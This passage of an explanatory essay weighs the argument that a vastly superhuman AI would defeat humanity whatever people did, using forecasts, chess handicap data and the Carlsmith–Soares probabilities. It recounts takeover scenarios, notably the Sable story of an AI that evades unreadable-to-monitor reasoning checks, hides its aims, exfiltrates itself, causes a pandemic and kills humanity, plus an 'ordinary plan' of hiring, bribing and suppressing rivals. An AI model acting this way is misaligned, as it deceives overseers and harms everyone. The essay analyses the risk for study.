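# The argument that vastly superhuman AI makes the non-technical steps to catastrophe irrelevant

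## What does the argument claim?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. Researchers, executives and professional forecasters have estimated the probability of this for years, and such an estimate is known as "P(doom)". Harford (2026) noted in *The problem with P(doom)* that the term became mainstream around the time that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

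Estimates differ enormously, including between professions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists argued for four months with superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI, and neither group changed the other's estimates much. The median AI expert gave extinction by 2100 a 3 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. Specialists also disagree among themselves. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) contrasts a 25 percent estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with a panel of experts who gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 a 2 percent chance. The institute presents Amodei's figure as a chance of extinction,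 whereas the panel considered any event that kills more than a tenth of humanity, so the disagreement is wider than the gap between the two numbers.

According to this argument, an AI far enough beyond human ability would win a struggle against humanity whatever armies and health services did. The only open questions are then whether anyone builds such a system and what goals it ends up with, and those are questions about machine learning. The argument is a reply to a common objection to outsiders siding with the pessimistic specialists, which is that an AI could exterminate humanity only by winning some kind of struggle, and people who train models have no special knowledge of wars, epidemics or supply chains. Proponents concede that the specialists lack this knowledge but deny that it matters.

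### The chain from construction to extinction

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe usually break it into steps. *Technical steps* concern whether developers can build the AI, how capable it is and what goals it has. *Non-technical steps* concern the world around the AI, such as institutions, logistics, weapons and what humans need to survive.

| Link | What has to happen | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Built | Developers create a system powerful enough to threaten humanity | Technical |
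| Misaligned | The system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or humanity want | Technical |
| Acts | The system moves against people in pursuit of those goals | Mostly technical |
| Unstopped | Governments, companies and armed forces fail to stop it | Non-technical |
| Lethal | It has the means to kill every human, however remote | Non-technical |

The border is less clear than it looks in the table. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity might survive. In two of them the dangerous systems never appear, either because the science proves too hard or because humanity bans the research. A ban is a political event, and it breaks the chain at the "built" link. The argument about vastly superhuman AI covers only what happens once the system exists, so it has no bearing on whether a ban is likely.

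Each link has a *conditional probability*, which is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. For example, a commuter might miss her train one morning in ten. She is late for work one day in eight overall, but nine days in ten when she misses the train, because the next one leaves an hour later. The chance that tomorrow she misses the train and arrives late is 1/10 × 9/10, or 9 percent. Using her overall rate of lateness instead would give 1/10 × 1/8, or just over 1 percent, which is far too low.

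For the AI chain the same rule gives, with the bar read as "given":

P(extinction by this route) = P(built) × P(misaligned | built) × P(acts | built, misaligned) × P(unstopped | all earlier links) × P(lethal | all earlier links)

Anything the earlier links establish about the AI also holds in the later ones. The question at the fourth link is therefore whether governments could stop an AI with the abilities it must have had to get this far, which is narrower than whether they could stop a rogue AI in general.

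Cappelen and colleagues compare the same structure to a row of coins, one for each way of surviving, that humanity tosses in order until one lands heads. The last coin is oversight, the hope that people can detect and disable a powerful system with hostile goals. The argument claims that this coin almost never lands heads when the system is vastly superhuman. Cappelen and colleagues' own pessimism about oversight comes instead from considering a span of a few thousand years, over which small risks add up and every safety technique depends on some fallible human or switch. One could accept that reasoning and still doubt that any single confrontation is hopeless.

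### The premises

Versions of the argument are common. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, sorted people's reasoning into recurring chains and found 14 chains, from 12 speakers, in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. In another six chains, from four speakers, the intelligence gap alone makes the AI uncontrollable. *Superintelligence* means AI that exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. That is a fairly low bar for this argument, which also depends on the AI's *capability lead*, meaning how far it exceeds humans equipped with their tools and their other AI systems when it acts against them.

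Put carefully, the argument runs:

1. A system with a vast capability lead can overcome any response that humans make.
2. A misaligned system with such a lead would do so.
3. So, given a misaligned system with a vast capability lead, the non-technical links have a probability close to one.
4. So the estimate of extinction risk turns on whether someone builds such a system and whether it is misaligned.

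The idea behind premise 1 is older than the current dispute. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity's prospects to those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. He calls the stronger party's position a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority, in technology and otherwise, to take control of the world against all opposition. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives the modern form of the premise, calling it plausible that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate humanity if it wanted to.

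History offers some test cases, but none is clear-cut. In an online discussion of Bostrom's concept, opened by Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Others answered that epidemics and large numbers of local allies were responsible for much of this. Another suggested example was the American monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945, but someone replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a great deal of territory, most of its industry and much of its army. Both disagreements were as much about the defenders as about the weapons. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* makes the point more generally, saying that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

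The argument needs "vast" to describe mental abilities (speed, planning, scientific skill). Premise 1 is then a substantial claim about how far such abilities translate into control over a physical world full of opponents. If "vast" simply meant "large enough to beat any response", premise 1 would be true by definition, and a forecaster who expects very clever AI could not use it to conclude that the AI would win.

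Premise 2 is about motive. It is usually supported by the claim that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system able to dominate humanity could pursue whatever it wanted without interference. Whether the premise is believable depends on what "misaligned" means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The system is misaligned on a broad definition, because its makers did not want that goal, but it is hard to see why it would disempower anyone. The paper suggests a much stronger sense, "catastrophic underweighting", in which the system counts some kinds of human disempowerment as far less bad than it should. Premise 2 is believable in that sense. But if a forecaster uses the broad sense to argue that misalignment is likely and the strong sense to argue that it is fatal, the product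 of the two probabilities will be too high.

Even strong misalignment may not be enough to cause catastrophe. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) assumes an AI that gives human welfare no weight, and then weakens humanity's position step by step. If several such AIs compete, people can flee the worst of them, which limits how much any one can take. If a single AI has no rivals and people have nowhere to go, it still does better by taking part of what they produce each year than by ruining them. In this model, the worst outcome requires that humans cannot impose credible sanctions, that they cannot leave, and that the AI cares little about the future.

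Thompson's economic reasoning is a serious challenge to premise 2, but it depends on human output being worth something to the AI. A system whose machines could do everything people do, at lower cost and on the same land, would have little reason to keep its subjects productive, and this situation seems more likely the larger the capability lead. The reasoning is therefore weaker against the vastly superhuman systems the argument is about than against moderately superior ones.

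### Takeover and extinction

Thompson's patient autocrat also shows why takeover and extinction need to be distinguished. *Takeover* means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains lasting control over humanity, whether or not it kills anyone. *Extinction* means the death of every human. Premises 1 and 2 as written imply humanity's defeat, which amounts to takeover. Extinction requires the further premise that the winner would kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect of what it does with the planet.

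Authors define "doom" differently. Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, but they exclude a world in which AIs hold political power and let people run their own lives. *Misalignment or misuse?* treats humanity's loss of control over its future as a main reason to regard a takeover as a catastrophe. A reader who moves between such sources can easily mistake a probability of takeover for a probability of extinction.

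*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates these endpoints in its calculations. It states that advanced AI does not imply human extinction, and it splits the risk from a catastrophe into two factors: the chance that the catastrophe happens and the chance that humanity never recovers from it. An AI disaster that killed billions but left survivors who recovered would count fully toward the first factor and add nothing to permanent loss.

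Extinction does not require takeover. Ruling the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler has to withstand every later attack. A system could release something lethal and be destroyed along with its victims, without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage. So the argument describes only one route to extinction, and a forecaster estimating the total risk has to add the risk from the others.

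### A weak reading and a strong reading

People who make the argument can mean either of two things. On the *weak reading*, the later links are nearly certain if the capability lead is vast. This is step 3, and because it is conditional, someone who thinks vast leads are very unlikely can accept it without raising their estimate of the risk. On the *strong reading*, knowledge of the non-technical links adds nothing to the forecast, so nobody needs to study armies, vaccines or food stocks to estimate the chance of extinction from AI.

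A line of algebra separates them. Let S stand for "someone builds a misaligned system that has a vast capability lead when it acts". Then

P(extinction from AI) = P(S) × P(extinction | S) + P(not S) × P(extinction | not S)

The weak reading sets P(extinction | S) close to one and does not constrain the second product. The strong reading also requires the second product to be negligible, which premises 1 and 2 give no reason to believe. It could be negligible if misaligned systems hardly ever acted against people until their lead was vast, but that is a prediction about how AI will develop and when it will act, and it has to come from outside the argument.

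Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to a misaligned AI turning on humanity. If that AI is certain to be vastly superhuman, and the remaining steps to extinction then have a 98 percent chance of happening, the risk of extinction is 19.6 percent. No discovery about institutions or weapons could change that figure much. But if the AI is vastly superhuman in only half of those cases, the other half adds between almost nothing and 10 percentage points, depending on how likely people are to stop a less capable system and survive what it did. The total risk is then between about 10 and 20 percent, and narrowing that range requires non-technical knowledge.

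Less dominant systems are plausible. Cappelen and colleagues describe a threat from numbers alone, in which millions of AIs of roughly human ability control weapons systems and large parts of the economy. In such a conflict, the quality of the human response could clearly matter.

Expert forecasts fit the weak reading, within limits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 a 2 percent chance if AI progress is slow and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. The estimate clearly depends on capability, but the 10 percent figure does not test step 3, because the rapid scenario does not stipulate misalignment and describes AI that matches or surpasses the best humans, which is far less than a vast lead. The experts' written reasons are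 harder to reconcile with the strong reading. They thought faster progress was dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, and some expected warning shots, meaning serious but survivable AI disasters, to lead to protective rules before anything worse happened. These reasons concern non-technical links and assume a period in which AI is dangerous but not unbeatable.

The 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book already centered on whether there would be such a period. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed there that very fast gains in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

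## Why expect defeat without knowing how it would happen?

Nobody can list every response humanity might make to a hostile AI, let alone explain how the AI would beat each one. Defenders of premise 1 think they don't need to do either. Their best-known argument is the chapter *We'd Lose* in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the system they fear as smarter than humanity collectively, although they also use "superintelligence" in its usual, weaker sense.

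### Speed, copies and unknown weapons

The case begins with the advantages a mind gets from running on computers. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, that the switches in a chip flip far faster than neurons fire, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. If a government took one day to agree on a response, a machine thinking at a thousand times human speed would have the equivalent of almost three years to prepare for it. Such a system could also hold far more in memory and avoid some of the irrational habits of human thinking.

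Raising a human adult takes about 20 years, but a program can copy itself almost at once, and every copy can work around the clock toward the same goal, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Even without a body, a program could pay people to act for it, blackmail them, break into the systems that run infrastructure and eventually control robots. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account, which asked its audience for money to hire a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The example shows that software can attract money, but defeating a state would take much more than that.

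A superhuman AI might also use technology that nobody has discovered yet. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 that has to fight a modern army. The regiment would lose, even though its officers could not have described a guided missile beforehand.

This comparison shows that a side can lose to weapons it cannot imagine, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence produces such weapons quickly. Modern soldiers would beat cavalrymen because they have two more centuries of science and industry, not because they are noticeably cleverer. The comparison doesn't show how much of that development a superior mind could skip, which depends on the experiments, materials and time required.

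### The story of Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a long story to make defeat easier to picture, and SuperSummary outlines it chapter by chapter. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and leaves it to work on hard mathematics overnight. Sable's reasoning drifts into a form that the company's monitors cannot read, and it hides both its abilities and its aims. After Galvanic releases it to customers, Sable steals a copy of itself, gathers money, computing power and human helpers, and hinders rival AI projects. It then causes a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves the survivors dependent on AI for medicine and on robots for labor. Three years after its escape, Sable figures out how its own mind works and redesigns itself into a superintelligence. It remakes the planet for its own purposes, killing the remaining humans deliberately or as a side effect.

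Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending of the story as a prediction. On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they deliberately made the plot slow and easy to follow. They think a jump straight to superintelligence is entirely plausible.

Sable becomes vastly superhuman only at the end of the story, after humanity has already lost. So if the story is believable, a vast capability lead is not necessary for defeat. But the story also does not illustrate premise 1, because the struggle takes place while Sable still depends on human institutions and human mistakes. Kraus's objection that several of those mistakes are unrealistic concerns human countermeasures.

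At many points Sable tries several tactics at once, and the narrators do not say which one works. This reasoning is sound if the tactics are independent. If an AI had ten independent routes to a goal, each with a 25 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten would fail is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6 percent. A critic who shows that one route is unlikely to work has therefore done little to show that the AI would fail. However, the routes are rarely independent. If investigators discovered the AI early, they might close most of them at once.

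### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish hard calls about the future from easy ones. For example, it is easy to predict that a person will lose to Stockfish, a leading chess engine, but hard to predict which moves the engine will make, because anyone who could do that reliably would play as well as the engine does.

The easy call depends on a record of past results. Chess players use the Elo rating system, which turns such a record into a forecast. A player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score, on average,

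1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A player 400 points behind should score about 9 percent. At 2,400 points behind, which is roughly where a weak club player stands against Stockfish, the figure is one in a million. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics.

The inference is safe in chess because both players know the fixed rules, the difference in skill has been measured over thousands of games, and the two sides start with the same pieces.

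The world meets these conditions poorly, because neither side in a struggle between humans and an AI would know all the rules of physics, biology and human politics. Defenders of the argument think this favors the AI, because it would discover tricks that people have missed. Critics reply that the world, unlike chess, has many rules that even a brilliant mind has to learn by experiment.

The players are not fixed either. Windows on Theory, a computer science blog, points out that humans in a real contest can use every tool they have, including AI, which a chess player facing an engine is not allowed to do. Kraus suggests that billions of highly competent AI agents might exist before the first superintelligence does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans would not know how to steer those agents well enough to keep them on humanity's side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another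 instead. If they are right, the additional agents would worsen humanity's position.

The skill gap is harder still to establish, because there is no rating for skill at taking over the world. Accepting that the AI is vastly superhuman means accepting a gap in mental ability, but how much that gap matters depends on the game. No engine can beat a careful adult at tic-tac-toe. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom" and expects it to vary by task. Headroom is probably large in direct competition, where a slight advantage can decide the result, but may be small in predicting chaotic systems such as the weather. A campaign against humanity would involve both kinds of task.

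Equal material is the condition that most clearly fails. At the start, humans would own the armies, power stations and chip factories, and the AI would own almost nothing. But chess offers evidence about unequal starts too, because a weaker player can be given a head start by removing some of the strong player's pieces.

### Chess with missing pieces

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur rated about 1,100, reports beating Stockfish in about 2 percent of games when the engine played without a rook, half when it lacked both bishops, and about 90 percent when it lacked its queen. By the Elo formula, a 90 percent score corresponds to a lead of about 380 points. Stockfish's rating was some 2,400 points above titotal's, so the missing queen was worth about 2,800 points of skill for this player.

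Such results suggest that resources easily outweigh intelligence. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reached that conclusion by calculation. It assumed a pawn was worth 200 rating points, so AlphaZero, an engine rated about 3,500, would fall to about 1,500 without its queen. A typical grandmaster, rated 2,500, should then beat it easily and reliably.

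But engines normally learn from games that start even, and a player who is losing from the first move has to play differently. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* correctly guessed that an engine trained to play with fewer pieces would do much better. Volunteers have since built versions of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero for these handicap games. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler has described Leela's unusual style in them. Keeping the position tense matters more than finding the objectively best move, and Leela will sometimes give up even more material to maintain the tension.

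Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) shows how much the training helped. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat an early version, which played without a knight, by 7 points to 3. That December a version with a specialized network played with the same handicap against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, and won 9.5 to 4.5. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, later lost 14 to 2 in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. According to the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, this was a comparatively good result, since other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 games without winning once.

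Humans benefit from having more time against an engine that plays without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games against humans with an average rating of 2,166, who had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. The engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 22 out of 31, or 71 percent. By the Elo formula, that score puts it about 155 points above its opponents, so Leela without a rook performed like a human rated about 2,321.

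In blitz against top-50 players with an average rating of 2,714, the engine gave the same handicap and scored 75 percent, a performance of about 2,909, which is nearly 600 points higher. Most of the difference comes from the humans, who play much worse when hurried. This gives some support to the emphasis on thinking speed in "We'd Lose", since a much faster opponent would leave humanity similarly rushed. It also suggests that slowing a conflict down would help the defenders a lot. Even in the slow games, an extra rook left the humans little room for error, and none won with an accuracy score below 97 percent, as measured by Stockfish.

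The largest handicaps still favor the best humans, though by less than the Effective Altruism Forum calculation implied. The calculation rated Leela at about 1,500 without its queen, but in blitz a person now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master, the rank below grandmaster and typically around 2,400, to break even against it with that handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a public contest in which the engine gave up its queen in return for one of its opponent's knights. Several grandmasters tried, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The organizers expect the engine to do worse with every extra minute on the clock. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* records that Benjamin, a grandmaster, narrowly won a match of slow games in which the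 engine gave up only a knight.

In these matches, a large enough gap in skill overcame a serious material disadvantage, and did so more often than a sensible-looking calculation predicted. But some disadvantages are too large for even a vastly superhuman player. How large a disadvantage the engine can overcome depends on the time allowed and on how the engine trained. There is plenty of evidence about this in chess, since Leela's handicap versions had played more than a million games by December 2025. No comparable record exists for conflicts between humans and AI, and it is unclear whether the differences between chess and the world make an AI's victory more or less likely. An AI could bribe soldiers and officials to change sides, which is impossible with chess pieces, but people could try to win by unplugging the AI, which chess players aren't allowed to do.

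### An ordinary plan

Some people reject the argument because they reject the exotic technologies it uses as examples, such as microscopic self-replicating factories. One response is to suppose that the AI cannot improve itself, cannot invent fundamentally new technology and is no more persuasive than a gifted human. It is still smarter and much faster than people, it can run on any computer it gains access to, and it is loose on the internet. In this scenario, the AI earns money and hires people. It uses what it gains to gain more, prevents rival AIs from emerging, and puts its own people into positions of authority. Eventually it automates the industries it depends on and no longer needs humans.

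*Book Review*, a largely sympathetic online review of Yudkowsky and Soares, endorses this version of the case, arguing that the AI will still get what it wants, however many unfamiliar technologies one rules out. According to AI Frontiers, the book itself holds that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity because it could be copied and would be fast. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and command more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated.

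If people can already carry out every step, it is puzzling that no human group has carried out all of them. Part of the reason must be that human conspirators tire, quarrel, grow old and betray each other, and that most people want things other than limitless power. Copies of one program might escape most of these problems, but they would have to keep to a common plan while doing different jobs for months or years, and nobody has seen whether they would.

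Preventing rivals is the least ordinary step in the plan. *Book Review* lists it among three difficult steps in the Sable story: the AI's many copies have to work together, one AI has to get well ahead of all the others, and people have to fail to identify the threat in time to organize a response. The reviewer doubts that the last is much of an obstacle, citing leaded gasoline, which stayed in use for decades despite clear warning signs. But the reviewer accepts that the scenario would look different if the AI faced other minds of similar ability.

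An ordinary plan, in which the AI makes money, recruits helpers and avoids the police, is easier to believe than one that relies on unknown physics. But people who study fraud, organized crime and coups have knowledge relevant to an ordinary plan, whereas if the winning moves were beyond human understanding, forecasters could only estimate the size of the gap between the AI's abilities and ours. The version of the argument that is easiest to believe therefore gives the least support to the strong reading, which holds that such knowledge adds nothing.

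### Does intelligence just mean power?

In a 2026 post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Dwarkesh Patel raised a problem with defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. When he gave someone this definition, the person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that the definition amounts to a definition of power, and that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

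This would make premise 1 true by definition, as would defining "vast" as "large enough to win", although Patel does not say so explicitly. Observers could not then tell that a system was superintelligent from its brilliance at programming or mathematics. They would first need to know that it could defeat its opponents, which is the point in dispute. *Book Review* explains that Yudkowsky and Soares break intelligence down into predicting the world and steering it toward a chosen outcome. Their account is exposed to this problem because steering the world is close to having power over it.

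A narrower definition, such as skill at abstract reasoning, avoids the circularity but weakens the link to power, at least among humans. Patel observes that physicists do not run the world. Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that make large numbers of people cooperate, and that a president has it because millions of citizens regard the government as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, while Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire.

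The handicap matches suggest a way to answer the objection about definitions. In chess, skill is separate from resources, so an engine that starts without its queen is no less skilled. Steering ability can likewise mean how much an agent achieves with given resources, so that Stalin's command of a state no longer counts as intelligence. This fixes the definition, but whether the more skilled side wins becomes an empirical question again. The answer depends on what each side starts with and how far superior skill can make up for a shortage of resources.

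In comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, some readers of the post argued that people are so alike in intelligence that comparing presidents with physicists reveals little, and that the relation between humans and lions would be a better guide. Others noted that an AI able to copy itself is already a group, and that a candidate who could talk to every voter individually would have a large advantage in winning trust. This is partly compatible with Patel's view that collective intelligence is much more powerful than individual intelligence, and that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways. That process would be gradual, leaving time for markets and laws to matter, unlike a sudden defeat by a single superior mind.

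### How large an advantage is intelligence?

Grace doubts that greater intelligence leads to greater power, even when the two are clearly distinguished. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help in gaining control, and she knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should eventually outweigh a disadvantage in everything else. Elephants, for example, are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. Grace also cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, an advantage that falls far short of domination.

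Her explanation is that humans owe most of their power to one another. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, and Bob, an average person in modern America who can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the intelligence Bob benefits from is other people's. For the same reason, we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any individual to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the mathematician John von Neumann, who was among the cleverest of them, worked on it.

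One objection is that humans are too similar for differences in their income or influence to be informative. Grace anticipates this and disputes it, again using chess. She roughly estimates that the best human players are about 2,000 rating points above the worst, and that amateur play is 400 to 2,800 points above random moves. Human skill can therefore cover a large part of the scale. Her point about chess is fair, but it is little help in judging scales that extend far beyond the human range, which is where premise 1 places the system.

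A better reply to Grace starts from her own explanation, that power comes from large communities that share knowledge and coordinate. A million fast copies of a capable AI might count as such a community, and they could start with most of what humanity has written down. Grace largely accepts this, and guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. But she still sees obstacles, because some knowledge exists only in habits, relationships and factories, and AIs that cannot own property, vote or earn wages would have trouble turning clever work into influence of their own.

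Grace's objection concerns systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. It is strong for those systems but much weaker against the vast lead that premise 1 assumes. She thinks that AIs slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, and that AIs as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably could. The range between those two cases is enormous, and the outcome for a system within it would depend heavily on the resources and allies it had when the conflict began.

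## How much do the later steps change the estimate?

People who disagree about the risk from AI may disagree about whether anyone will build a dangerous system, what it will want, or whether it would win. In one published exchange, two people assigned probabilities to the same six premises and reached overall estimates more than tenfold apart. Comparing their probabilities lets us measure how much each of these disagreements matters.

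### One argument, two sets of numbers

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, broke the case for worry into six premises about the years up to 2070. He focused on what he called APS systems (for "advanced, planning, strategically aware"). Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. It also makes plans and understands what it would gain from having power over people. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, since the system needs to excel only at some tasks.

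In his reply, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares quickly chose his own numbers, to the nearest 5 percent. Each number in the table is conditional on the premises above it.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
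| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 69%** |

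Both men thought the product of their own probabilities was too low. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that do not fit the premises, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Soares said his real estimate was above 69 percent. Neither man's estimate is a probability of extinction, because the fifth premise describes a takeover that people might survive.

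### Where the gap comes from

Carlsmith's probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 0.21, and those for the last three multiply to 0.25. Soares's products are 0.77 and 0.90. Soares is therefore higher by a factor of roughly 3.7 in each half, which produces the overall gap of about 13. On a logarithmic scale, the later steps account for half of the disagreement.

If Soares persuaded Carlsmith that the last three premises were certain, Carlsmith's estimate would rise 16 percentage points, from 5 percent to 21 percent, still far below Soares's 69 percent. If Soares instead adopted Carlsmith's numbers for those premises, Soares's estimate would fall 50 points, to 19 percent. In absolute terms, the later steps matter most to someone who already thinks that people will build misaligned systems.

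The line between premises 3 and 4 only roughly separates the technical steps from the non-technical ones. Premise 3 depends partly on how cautious companies are about what they deploy. Carlsmith doubts premise 4 both because the systems' abilities might be limited and because society might respond to earlier accidents. Premise 6 is a value judgment that no capability lead could settle. The claim that a vastly superhuman AI would win bears most directly on premise 5. Setting the probability of that premise alone to 100 percent raises Carlsmith's estimate from 5 percent to 13 percent.

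Premise 5 is also where Carlsmith and Soares differ most, by a factor of 2.4, followed by premise 3, at 2.25. Carlsmith gave premise 5 40 percent because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, a long way from the defeat of humanity. He thought the world might still respond well enough to prevent that defeat, especially if AI capabilities were growing slowly.

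Superforecasters get much more of their optimism from the later steps than Carlsmith does. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked them to assess the same premises, and *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) compares their answers with his. They gave premise 4 a probability of 25 percent and premise 5 a probability of 5 percent. Together those two steps divide the risk by 80, whereas Carlsmith's numbers divide it by about 4, so an argument that made both steps certain would raise the superforecasters' estimate by a much larger factor. Carlsmith did not move far toward their view.

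### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also complained that splitting a forecast into many steps tends to make the answer too low. The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of becoming the Republican presidential nominee. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, and so at most a 2 percent chance overall. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky called this a clear case of an error he had been warning about.

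By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of Silver's six stages. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, prediction markets then gave him a 75 percent chance of the nomination, whereas even odds at each of the two remaining stages would have given him 25 percent. The entry allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver was more likely wrong about the later stages. A candidate who had already won the early contests was probably much stronger than Silver had supposed, and would not face even odds at the end.

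If an argument has n steps and each gets a noncommittal 50 percent, the product is 1 in 2^n. Six steps give 1.6 percent and three give 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. Soares pointed out that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent falls between the two, and worried that it mostly reflected the method of multiplying steps.

The estimate for each step should assume that the earlier steps have happened, and an invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In the dangerous kind, each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 90 percent chance of happening. In the safe kind, each has a 10 percent chance. Before any step has happened, each has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6 percent. The correct chance that all six happen is about 27 percent, because each step that happens makes the later ones more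 likely. Once the first step has happened, the world is probably the dangerous kind, and the chance of the second step is 82 percent. After two steps, the chance of the third is 89 percent.

Whether this applies to AI depends on whether something links the steps in the same way. Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need several separate things to be true, and that their probabilities should then be multiplied. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery next New Year's Day and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought a good breakdown should find whatever makes the steps tend to occur together and turn it into a premise. His candidates included very fast growth in AI capabilities and civilization's general incompetence. But he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and how well society responds to the problem.

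Carlsmith partly conceded the point on premise 5, where it matters most for the later steps. He was considering a higher probability for that premise, because if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, it may also be able to disempower all of humanity. Soares thinks few systems could do the first but not the second.

An appendix to Carlsmith's report compresses the argument from six premises into three, to which he gives 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product is again about 5 percent, but it should have been higher if the number of steps drove his answer. This is only weak evidence against Soares's diagnosis, since Carlsmith admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the longer version. Soares gave the three premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, which raised his own estimate from 69 to 77 percent, and he took the difference as a sign that he had made the same error himself. The last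 of the three premises covers everything that happens after deployment. It accounts for slightly more than half of the gap between the two men's estimates, so the even split found earlier does not depend on having six premises.

The superforecasters' answers look more suspicious. They gave premise 6 40 percent, so their probabilities for the last three premises multiply to 0.5 percent. Yet they put the chance that all six are true at 1 percent, which is higher than a single consistent forecaster could give. Summary figures for a group do not have to multiply exactly, but the discrepancy is in the direction Soares would expect.

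### Which side has to get everything right?

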